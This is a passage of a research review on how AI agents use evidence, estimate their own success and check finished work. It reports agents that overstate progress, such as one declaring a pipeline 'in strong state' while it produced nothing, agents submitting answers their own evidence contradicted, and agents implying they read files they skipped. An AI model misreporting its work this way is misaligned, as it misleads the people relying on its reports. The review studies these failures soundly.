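| Hypothesis | A claim about the answer that the agent could still revise |
| Test | An action that seeks information |
| Evidence | Any result that the environment returns |
| Judgment | An interpretation of the evidence |
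| Commitment | Settling on an answer without full support and refusing to revise it |

The same model then drew arrows between the labelled steps. An arrow can run from a hypothesis to its test, from a test to the evidence it produced, from evidence to the judgment it informed, or from a judgment to a hypothesis it contradicts. The paper also lists "update" as a label, but in its instructions an update is an arrow from an old hypothesis to the revised one.

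In one trajectory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectra, including a proton NMR spectrum, which shows how many hydrogen atoms occupy each kind of position in a molecule. The agent's hypothesis was that the compound was an isopropyl ester. It tested this by simulating that ester's proton NMR spectrum. The evidence was that the simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogens where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent then made the judgment "So this isn't isopropyl ester." The graph therefore has an arrow marking a contradiction between this judgment and the hypothesis.

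This graph has no arrow to a revised hypothesis, which a sound investigation would have. The agent wrote that simulations are approximations and can have errors, and it submitted the isopropyl ester. The excuse was poor, because an imprecise simulation might shift a signal slightly, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure.

In another trajectory, the same model requested a list of molecules with the right chemical formula and received 20, including the correct answer. It wrote that it would look through them, then guessed structures one by one without using the list. The graph has no arrow from this evidence to any later judgment or hypothesis. Engländer and colleagues' agents similarly failed to use planted solutions, but this agent had requested the list itself.

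### How often agents left evidence unused

Ríos-García and colleagues searched the graphs for such patterns. In 68% of trajectories, the agent left some evidence unused, and in 53% it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. In 71% it never revised a hypothesis, and in 26% it revised one in response to refuting evidence. In only 7% did it run several independent tests of the same hypothesis. These rates differed considerably between models.

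| Share of trajectories with | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some unused evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| No revised hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| A revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| An unresolved contradiction | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Commitment to an untested hypothesis | 5% | 10% | 11% |

The 68% figure counts every trajectory with at least one unused result, including those in which the agent used most of its evidence. Suppose an agent makes 20 observations and uses each with a probability of 95%. The chance that it leaves at least one unused is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An agent that collects more evidence has more chances to leave some unused. This may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, has the highest rate in the first row.

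Some of the unused evidence was also not useful, because the labelling instructions count every result as evidence, even a message that a file has been saved. This may be why the rate of unused evidence was highest, at 82%, in the domains where agents follow a procedure, and lowest, at 60%, where they had to test hypotheses. The paper concludes that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task, but they did best on this measure in the domains where evidence mattered most.

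The 71% figure has a similar weakness, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it. The graphs count patterns whether or not the final answer was correct, so they can't be used to tell justified persistence from stubbornness. Kang and colleagues' count of confirmatory reflections had the same problem. A revision appeared in 29% of trajectories and one prompted by refutation appeared in 26%, which implies that when agents did revise a hypothesis, they nearly always did so in response to evidence.

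Unresolved contradictions are closer to confirmation bias, because the agent has evidence against its hypothesis but neither revises the hypothesis nor proposes an alternative. They appeared in 8% to 24% of trajectories, depending on the model. This is a serious fault in a scientific assistant, but it is much less common than one would think from the larger figures.

### What the labels can miss

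Three experts checked the labels and arrows in 25 trajectories from a set of 626. They agreed with the labelling model on 95.7% of items and with one another on 92.6%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.067. As the paper notes, kappa becomes misleadingly low when reviewers accept nearly everything. But the low value also means that the experts seldom rejected the same items, so the check provides little evidence about which labels are doubtful. The paper's preferred measure, 0.853, is twice the rate of agreement among the experts, minus one.

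The larger problem is that the experts judged only the arrows the model had drawn, while evidence counts as unused when it has no arrow. Their approval therefore doesn't show how many arrows the model missed. It probably missed some, because its instructions were to leave out uncertain arrows. It also read the trajectory in 20-message windows that started 15 messages apart, so two messages only six apart could never appear in the same window. Each missed arrow can make evidence look unused or a hypothesis look untested.

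The graphs can also miss revisions because they record only what the agent wrote, whereas the belief probes in the previous section read a model's internal scores. An agent that drops one hypothesis and starts testing another without saying so might seem never to have revised anything. The paper's appendix also gives conflicting figures for how often agents revise after refutation. Its introduction gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the detailed results give 41% and 21%, which fit the overall 26%.

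None of this affects the individual examples. The agent in the isopropyl ester example wrote down what contradicted its answer and then submitted that answer anyway. It remains uncertain how common such cases are.

### The model or the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked whether success depended more on the model or on the scaffold. They first gave each model questions about the knowledge and reasoning needed in each domain, and estimated its abilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

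P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half.

They then used these abilities, along with the task and the scaffold, to predict success in the main experiment. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The paper concludes that better scaffolds can't repair the agents' reasoning.

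That conclusion is too broad. A factor's share of the variance depends on how much the experiment varies it. The three models differed greatly in ability, while both scaffolds were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. But in Zhao and colleagues' trials, the scaffold made a large difference. The analysis also covers only task success, not neglect of evidence. Since all the graphs came from ReAct, they can't show whether another scaffold would have reduced that neglect. However, human annotators labeled other behaviors, such as planning and validation attempts, in 773 trajectories from both scaffolds. Most of those behaviors varied more between models than between scaffolds.

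In another experiment, the researchers started agents partway through earlier successful or failed runs, using tasks that agents sometimes solved. They replayed either the first one or two steps of a run or all but the last one or two. The agent then continued without being told that it had not taken those steps itself.

| Replayed steps | Predicting material properties | Spectra and ion tasks |
|---|---|---|
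| First steps of a success | Better than starting fresh | Little or no gain |
| Nearly all of a success | Better than starting fresh | Sharp gain |
| Nearly all of a failure | At least 40% succeeded | At most 12% succeeded |

According to the paper's summary, the faulty reasoning patterns persist even when an agent is given a nearly complete successful trajectory. But this experiment measured success, which rose sharply in that condition, and an agent given all but the last step of a solution has little reasoning left to do.

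Agents that inherited a nearly complete failed trajectory on the spectra and ion tasks rarely recovered, which resembles the momentum that Anthropic observed in Mythos 5. However, some of these runs may have been impossible to recover. The ion task supplies a limited amount of solution, and the replay repeated every experiment, so a wasteful run could leave too little solution for new tests.

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the faults to the "base model", meaning the language model without its scaffold. That model has already completed all its training, so this doesn't show whether the faults come from pre-training or reinforcement learning. The tested version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, yet it revised hypotheses about as rarely as gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. That kind of training therefore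 doesn't seem necessary to produce the fault. It is unknown whether it makes the fault worse or better, because the study doesn't test any model both before and after reinforcement learning.

### Agents doing machine learning research

Longer projects give an agent more time to notice that its approach has failed, but also to become committed to it. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks from machine learning papers published in 2025. They kept each paper's data, evaluation program and older methods, but removed its new method. The agent had to invent a replacement that beat the older methods. An agent running GPT-5, with 12 hours and a $10 budget per attempt, did this in one of 15 attempts. In that attempt, it also beat the original paper's method.

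In the clearest case of overconfidence, the researchers had given the agent a description of the missing method. The task was to improve how a program that learns by trial and error reuses its past experience, and the method was to train a generator of artificial experience. The agent's logs showed at every checkpoint that the generator had produced nothing, but the agent wrote, "Pipeline is in strong state". The program's average score was then about 17, compared with 3,395 for the best older method. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the agent made optimistic statements after changing the code or launching a new job, not after measuring results.

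In another run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 mistook a crashed training job for one that was still running. The job's log had stopped growing at 12:57. Between 20:46 and 22:13, the agent checked the log at least six times, found the same size and timestamp, and remarked that the timestamp was stuck. But because the job was using more memory than before, the agent decided that training was progressing and that the computer had delayed writing to the file.

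Agents also made the opposite mistake of treating a lack of log output as failure rather than progress. When the GPT-5 agent could run several jobs at once, it launched three, saw that their logs were empty, concluded that they had failed and cancelled them all after 52 minutes. Neither this agent nor the one that assumed progress ran a test that could distinguish the two, such as checking whether the job was still producing new results. This suggests that some of these errors come from poor checking as well as optimism.

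The agents' hypotheses were also narrow. One task required a model to learn new categories without forgetting old ones, and in more than 20 runs, every method combined the same two techniques under different names. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that agents tended to attribute poor results to the settings or too little training time before considering a flaw in the method.

The researchers made these observations by reading more than 35 runs. They didn't count how often agents were overconfident, and they quoted striking cases. They also tested only finished models, so the study can't connect the behavior to reinforcement learning.

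Newer models still fall short of the standards of Epoch AI, a research organization that tests models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the leading models met about two-thirds of the grading criteria. A month later, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These overall results don't show whether the models neglected evidence or fell short for other reasons.

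### Keeping a written record of beliefs

An agent might find it harder to ignore evidence if it had to record how each result affected its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a scaffold called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol that requires this.

1. The agent registers a hypothesis, an observation that the hypothesis predicts, and the probability that it is true, with a reason.
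2. It runs a test and attaches the result to the hypothesis, stating whether the result supports it, counts against it or is inconclusive.
3. If the result comes from a computation or analysis, the agent must certify that the method was adequate and the result valid. Otherwise the result stays on record, but the probability can't change.
4. The agent states a new probability and explains it.
5. It can declare the hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above, and refuted only at 0.2 or below. It can shelve a hypothesis that it can't test further, but must give a reason.

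The agent can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only if the originals have evidence attached or have received a verdict. The record keeps every earlier entry, so a person can trace how the agent reached its conclusion.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tested the protocol with GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favors for different compounds, and why. For one family of crystals, the agent proposed that a textbook electronic effect explained the pattern and gave this a probability of 0.50. The evidence lowered it to 0.14. The agent refined the idea and gave the new version 0.58, but further evidence lowered that to 0.18. It then looked for another explanation, and its final rule included a different electronic effect.

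The researchers compared three runs under the protocol with three runs of an agent that made and revised plans. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. Under the protocol, the agent updated a belief directly after recording evidence 78% of the time. But this mostly shows that the agent used the tools it was given, since a call that changed a recorded probability counted as a belief update. It doesn't show that the protocol led to more accurate conclusions.

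The agent also sets the probabilities and certifies its own evidence, so the protocol can't prevent it from favoring an idea. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may have chosen those hypotheses well or tested them too gently. Merged hypotheses started at an average of 0.81, which already meets the threshold for support. A weaker model could also ignore the protocol. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 registered three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

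*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that such records help, because its tasks have known answers. In NewtonBench, for example, an agent must discover an altered law of physics by running experiments. The paper's scaffold, EpiCompass, requires each hypothesis to be a formula that a computer can run. It compares every formula with all the experiments so far and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. The agent then updates its beliefs, chooses each new hypothesis from four candidates, and reviews the whole record before submitting an answer.

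With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, this raised accuracy on NewtonBench from 46.6% with ReAct to 60.9%. The share of trajectories in which the agent recognized conflicting evidence but didn't revise its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, or from about 38 to 23 of 243. Claims that the agent's own data didn't support were more common and fell less sharply, from 25.1% to 19.8%.

Yu and colleagues then removed the parts of EpiCompass one after another to see which ones mattered.

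| Version | NewtonBench accuracy | Accuracy on enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Full EpiCompass | 60.9% | 79.0% |
| Without belief updates | 57.7% | 67.9% |
| Also without the final review | 54.6% | 64.2% |
| Also without the choice among candidates | 47.8% | 64.2% |

Belief updates accounted for most of the gain on enzyme reactions but only about a quarter of it on NewtonBench, where choosing among several hypotheses helped most. These shares may depend on the order in which the parts were removed. The model's training was the same in every version, so a scaffold can correct part of the fault without retraining. Ríos-García and colleagues had inferred otherwise from two simple scaffolds.

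## Coding agents that estimate their own chance of success

The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol made agents put a probability on each hypothesis but did not measure whether those probabilities were accurate. Accuracy is easier to measure in programming, where hidden tests can show whether the work succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues had three models from early 2026 estimate the chance of success on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks in real repositories. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files.

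One agent wrote the patch (the proposed changes to the code), and a fresh agent running the same model, with no memory of writing it, estimated the patch's chance of success. The experiment therefore shows how well a model judges the kind of work it produces, and any overconfidence can't come from an agent's bias toward a patch it remembers writing.

Some judges saw only the task and the repository, before work began. Others saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the trajectory, and a third group saw the finished patch. All had read-only access, so they could inspect the code but not see test results. The table shows their mean estimates.

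| Model | Actual success | Before work | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

When shown the finished patch, all three models predicted success at least twice as often as it occurred. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%. This asymmetry mostly reflects the same overconfidence, though Kaddour and colleagues call it striking. If a model gave every patch a 75% chance of success, all of its estimates for failed attempts would be above 70% and none of those for successful attempts would be below 30%.

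### Judging a finished patch

Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after the patch was finished, even though the judge could then look for mistakes in the patch. Separation is measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Model | Before work | Finished patch |
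|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 [0.50–0.75] | 0.58 [0.46–0.70] |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 [0.49–0.78] | 0.55 [0.42–0.67] |

The intervals are wide because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The order is the same for all three models, but that would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

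Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the judge's attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the judge estimated a 45% chance of success and wrote that the biggest risk was knowing the exact name that Chromium, the underlying browser engine, uses for the setting, which it couldn't look up. The judge that saw the patch estimated 82% and wrote that the "logic seems sound", but the patch failed. A patch can look just as tidy with the wrong name, so reading it did little to resolve the original doubt.

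A judge might also favor its own model's patches. In a check on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both models overrated both sets of patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

### Falling confidence during the work

Confidence fell as the work progressed in 71% of the attempts by GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% of those by Claude Opus 4.5, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". The mean estimates for eventual successes and eventual failures stayed within five percentage points of each other, so the drop would give a developer little help in deciding which attempts to stop early. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in the attempts that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points).

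The estimates rose again once the patch was complete, with Claude's mean going from 17% at the three-quarter mark to 61%. The judges may have been responding to how finished the work looked, since a half-written patch looks incomplete whether or not it will eventually pass.

Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 a quarter of the way through to 0.64 at the halfway point, so its later estimates may have carried some information. *Last Step Matters* (2026) studied longer tasks, in which agents search the web for an answer, and reports that stated confidence was a weak predictor of failure until close to the end. Halfway through, Qwen3.5-122B put its chance of success at 77% on average, but it succeeded 31% of the time.

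### Asking the judge to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the judge to look for problems, such as missed edge cases, before giving an estimate. One patch was supposed to make the book catalogue OpenLibrary return an additional identifier in its search results. The ordinary judge treated the patch as a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The judge looking for bugs traced the data further and found that a later function would drop the new field from the output. It estimated a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

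This prompt lowered the expected calibration error for all three models but roughly doubled the cost of each judgment, from $0.23 to $0.52. The lower error doesn't show that the judges found more real bugs, because most patches fail, and a prompt that lowered every estimate by the same amount would also bring the average closer to the actual success rate. To tell which had happened, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that didn't.

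| Model | Calibration error, ordinary → bug-finding | Fall for working patches | Fall for failed patches | AUROC, ordinary → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.42 → 0.30 | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.66 → 0.53 | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt lowered the judge's estimates without helping it distinguish failed patches from successful ones. Fitting a correction curve to the ordinary estimates, as described earlier, reduced the calibration error much further and required no search for bugs. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed patches, which suggests that they found some real faults, but with so few tasks these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09).

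Agreement among models did not reliably indicate a correct prediction either. Before work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When judging finished patches with the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct on 38% of those. Per 100 tasks, wrong shared predictions fell from about 76 to 27, while correct ones rose only from about 11 to 17.

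### Estimates by the agent doing the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In its first experiment, the models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. The prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

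The second experiment gave the predictions consequences. A model received nine contracts in turn, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and mixed them so that each contract had an even chance of being solvable. If a model accepts a share a of the solvable contracts and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

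½a − ½b

Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, because a and b are then both 1. A model that perfectly predicted which contracts it would complete successfully would earn 50 cents per contract. A companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), applied this calculation to GPT-4.1's estimates. A contractor should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success, but GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that it would have accepted every one under this rule. The best rule for GPT-4.1 was to accept only contracts it rated above 97%, which would have earned about 10 cents per contract. By the formula, a then exceeds b by only about 20 percentage points, so even the best threshold can't make up for weak discrimination.

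The models in the contract experiment could see all their earlier results and were prompted to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. After eight contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 nevertheless learned to decline more contracts and earned much more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The models' choices were close to rational given their stated estimates, so their poor decisions came mostly from errors in those estimates. This also suggests that the estimates reflect something the models act on.

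The third experiment is the closest to Kaddour and colleagues' work. Ten models attempted 499 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and re-estimated their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so their discrimination first improved and then declined.

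This is the opposite of the cold feet that Kaddour and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the agent in Barkan and colleagues' experiment was judging its own work in progress. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three of its methods, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. But the Kaddour and Barkan experiments also used different models and tasks, and neither had both the working agent and a fresh one judge the same trajectory.

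In the larger sample, four of the ten models gave final estimates that separated successes from failures significantly better than their first estimates did. This also casts doubt on the idea that seeing the finished work generally worsens judgment.

The four reasoning configurations that Barkan and colleagues tested did no better than the others, and sometimes worse. The researchers had expected reasoning models to do better, on the theory that their training encourages them to notice errors and change course. If reinforcement learning had taught these models to assess themselves well, it should have shown in these results. But a comparison between different models or reasoning settings can't show whether the training caused the overconfidence.

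### Models from later in 2026

Newer models are much more capable, and some give more modest estimates. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) had agents rebuild programs using only the compiled program and its documentation, then guess their own score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself, and sometimes guessed above 90% for work that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5, released in July, usually underrated itself by more than 10 points.

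Opus 5's modest estimates are less impressive than they sound, because its average score on these tasks was 96.8%, which left almost no room for overestimation. An estimate of 86% on every task would also have seemed modest. On the source code of the PHP language, one of the few programs that went badly, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

Looking at failed attempts alone is therefore more useful. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot and had to declare at the end whether they had completed the task, using only camera images and the robot's own readings. Claude Opus 5 ran in two scaffolds.

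| Agent | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | Ran out of budget before declaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, standard scaffold | 38 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 12 | 11 | 18 |

When Opus 5 gave a verdict on a failed attempt, it was wrong nearly half the time, while GPT-6 Astra was wrong in 3 of 17 cases. Astra's result is the best evidence here that a strong agent can recognize its failures. However, it rests on only 25 tasks, and a robot's dropping a cup may be easier to notice than a subtle bug.

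Astra was poor at judging code written by other agents. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten models, including Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each review 2,180 finished pieces of code, half of which were wrong. On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. The four Claude models and three Chinese models were lenient, accepting 77% to 95% of the wrong code. Astra and two other GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

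Youden's J scores such verdicts as the share of correct code a reviewer accepts minus the share of wrong code it accepts. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect reviewer scores 1. No model scored above 0.15. The strict reviewers differed from the lenient ones mainly in how much code they rejected. Similarly, the bug-finding prompt made GPT-5.2-Codex reject more code without helping it tell correct code from wrong code.

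This test was harder than Kaddour and colleagues'. Each wrong piece of code was paired with correct code that the same model wrote for the same request, so recognizing a difficult request didn't help a reviewer. In the earlier experiments, a judge could score above chance on difficulty alone. The wrong code also came from agents that had submitted it as complete, so it contained faults that an agent had already missed.

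Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. The models included Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with additional training for such tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the additional training reduced overconfidence from 38 points to 22. Success rose from 42% to 55%, while the predicted success rate implied by these figures fell only from about 80% to 77%. On the harder benchmark, success rose by about 10 points and predicted success fell by about 7. The training made the model's predictions more accurate mainly by raising its ability toward its confidence, as in Zhu's experiment with database queries. The comparison covers all of Tmax's additional training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

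### Trying to refute an action before taking it

A judge that reviews a patch is too late if the agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes BLACKSWAN, a scaffold in which the agent tries to prove each such action wrong before taking it. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper's example that a single black swan can refute the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove.

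Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent drafts requests for money to everyone on the invitation. BLACKSWAN holds back any action that would change something, and takes the agent through three steps:

1. **Expect.** The agent writes down what the action should achieve, in this case that everyone who attended receives a request for an equal share.
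2. **Suspect.** It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, and ties each to a part of the code it is about to run. For example, the list of recipients may include someone who didn't come.
3. **Test.** It looks for evidence on each suspicion, using what it has already seen or new actions that only read information, such as a search of the user's messages. It must then mark every suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle without running the action.

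If the agent confirms any suspicion, it has to draft a different action, which goes through the same steps if it would also change something. In this example, one guest had canceled by message. An agent that checked only the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation would have found no problem and charged someone who wasn't there.

Unlike in Estimate-Verify-Update, the agent states its expectation before it sees the result. It also has to finish listing its suspicions before it tests any of them. Otherwise, it might list only those it expects to dismiss easily.

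Oh and colleagues tested BLACKSWAN on AppWorld, the simulated mail, music and payment apps in which agents had ignored planted solutions. They used the model Qwen3.5-27B with extended reasoning on and off. The table shows the share of tasks completed in the harder of two test sets.

| Scaffold | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which runs every action at once | 58.4% | 48.0% |
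| Best competing method | 69.8% | 56.3% |
| BLACKSWAN | 84.7% | 81.5% |

BLACKSWAN without extended reasoning outperformed every competing method with it, so the gain doesn't come simply from more thinking. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it raised the success rate from ReAct's 38.1% to 50.8%. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, where ReAct already succeeded 98.8% of the time, BLACKSWAN added 0.7 points.

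BLACKSWAN's lead over other methods depends partly on how many worked examples their prompts contain. With more examples, the score of ACCORD, which looks for evidence that an action's requirements are met, rose from about 55% to 69% on the harder AppWorld tasks. BLACKSWAN's score hardly changed with more examples, so its lead over ACCORD shrank by more than half.

To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers varied the question the agent asked about an action and whether it had to write out its concerns before testing them. Reasoning was off in all four versions.

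| Question about the action | Concerns written out first | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| How could it be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking how the action could be wrong helped only when the agent settled on its list of suspicions beforehand. This may be one reason the bug-finding prompt did so little for GPT-5.2-Codex, which could form its doubts while reading the code. Another possible reason is that an agent in AppWorld can resolve many doubts by looking up a fact, whereas the judges of patches could not run the code.

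BLACKSWAN's verdicts also correlated with task success. It rejected the action that would have ended the task in 20.7% of failed tasks but only 2.9% of successful ones. ACCORD rejected that action slightly more often in successful tasks (4.1%) than in failed ones (1.8%).

Every version used the same model weights, so the trained model could already find many errors that it didn't normally look for. The experiment didn't include the model from before reinforcement training, so it can't show whether that training caused the model not to look for them. The checks are also expensive. BLACKSWAN cost 1.5 to 9.4 times as much as ReAct with three of the four models tested. With the fourth and strongest, GLM-5.3-Flash, it gained only 6 points on the harder AppWorld tasks.

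The most common remaining error was leaving out a required change. BLACKSWAN missed 16.1 such changes per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD. An agent can't try to refute an action it never proposes, so it can catch an omission only indirectly, for instance by questioning whether the task is finished.

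## Checks on finished work in terminal tasks and file reviews

BLACKSWAN forces an agent to look for faults before it acts. Most scaffolds leave the agent to decide what to check and when to stop. Two studies from September 2026 examined these decisions. In the first, agents working on a command line almost always checked their solutions but missed many errors. In the second, agents reviewing large sets of files often left some unread and then implied that they had read them all.

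### Grading the first complete solution

Luo and colleagues tested whether agents' checks worked by grading the solution that existed when the checking began. A final grade can't show this, because the agent may have changed its solution after checking it. They ran ten agents three times on each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench2.1.

In one example, an agent had to write a script that waits until a database is ready and then starts another program. The agent wrote its own code to split the database's address into parts. Before finishing, it tested an address that included a port number and got an error that the database "db:5432" did not exist. The code had used the host and port as the database name. The agent stopped using its own code to split the address and tested the script again.

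Luo and colleagues analyzed each trajectory in four steps:

1. Three language models read the trajectory without seeing its grade. They find the exact command after which a complete solution first exists, even if it is wrong. In the example, this is the command that wrote the first version of the script.
2. The same models record whether the agent then checked that solution, and whether the results showed an error, showed no error or were unusable. The majority decides.
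3. A program starts a fresh copy of the environment, repeats the agent's commands up to the first complete solution, and runs the benchmark's official tests on it.
4. The researchers compare this grade with the result of the agent's own check and with the grade of the final solution.

Agents produced a complete solution in 96% of the 2,669 trajectories, and the replay yielded a grade for 2,498 of them. The table gives the main rates, averaged over the ten agents.

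| Rate | Share of | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check attempted | All first solutions | 99.53% | 98–100% |
| Error detected | Wrong first solutions | 61.43% | 49–72% |
| Solution passed | Right first solutions | 90.25% | 87–93% |
| Error signal correct | Checks that showed an error | 92.65% | 85–99% |
| Pass correct | Checks that showed no error | 51.52% | 30–67% |
| Error repaired by the end | Wrong first solutions with a detected error | 49.36% | 24–76% |

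Suppose agents produce 100 first solutions, of which 30 are right. At the average rates, their checks give the following results.

| First solution | Check shows an error | Check shows no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 43 | 27 | 70 |
| Right | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

Of the 54 solutions that pass, 27 are right, so a pass raises the chance that a solution is right from 30% to 50%. An error signal is stronger evidence, since 43 of the 46 solutions that trigger one are wrong. Wrong solutions are 6.3 times as likely as right ones to trigger an error signal, while right solutions are only 2.3 times as likely as wrong ones to pass. The agents would then repair about 21 of the 43 detected errors.

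These figures depend heavily on how hard the tasks are. If 90 of the 100 first solutions were right and the agents checked them as well as before, about 95% of passes would be correct, but only about 41% of error signals would be. A developer may therefore be right to trust an agent's passing checks on easy work, but be badly misled by them when the same agent moves to harder work.

### What counts as a detected error

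The phrase "detected error" is misleading because Luo and colleagues told the three language models to count an error as exposed whenever the output visibly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent didn't notice. Agents may therefore have failed to repair some detected errors because they never noticed them. For example, an agent might have misread a notice about missing tests.

The models also classified only the first round of checks, which ends when the agent starts changing its solution in response. If an agent finds an error in a later round, the error still counts as missed. This seems to happen often. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first and final solutions, but by the paper's figures, repairs of errors detected in the first round account for only about 18.5 points. Most of the rest probably comes from later fixes to solutions that passed the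 first round. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the same calculation suggests that the agent later fixed roughly half of the errors it missed in the first round.

### How much the agents corrected

The terminal agents corrected many of their mistakes. On average, 31.9% of their first solutions and 57.3% of their final solutions were right, a net gain equal to 37% of the solutions that were wrong at first. By the same measure, the reasoning models that Kang and colleagues studied gained 7% to 19%. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, and the terminal agents had error messages to work from.

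Some of the gain may be ordinary work rather than correction, because a first complete solution can be a rough draft not intended for submission. The measurement also depends on finding the right command in the trajectory, since stopping the replay too early means grading unfinished work. The three language models agreed on the exact command in 74% of trajectories. In a comparison with 20 manually corrected trajectories, each model was fully right in 77% to 87% of cases, but the comparison covered whether a solution existed and how the check turned out, not the exact command.

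The agents differed widely.

| Agent | First solution right | Final solution right | Errors detected | Detected errors repaired | Passes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
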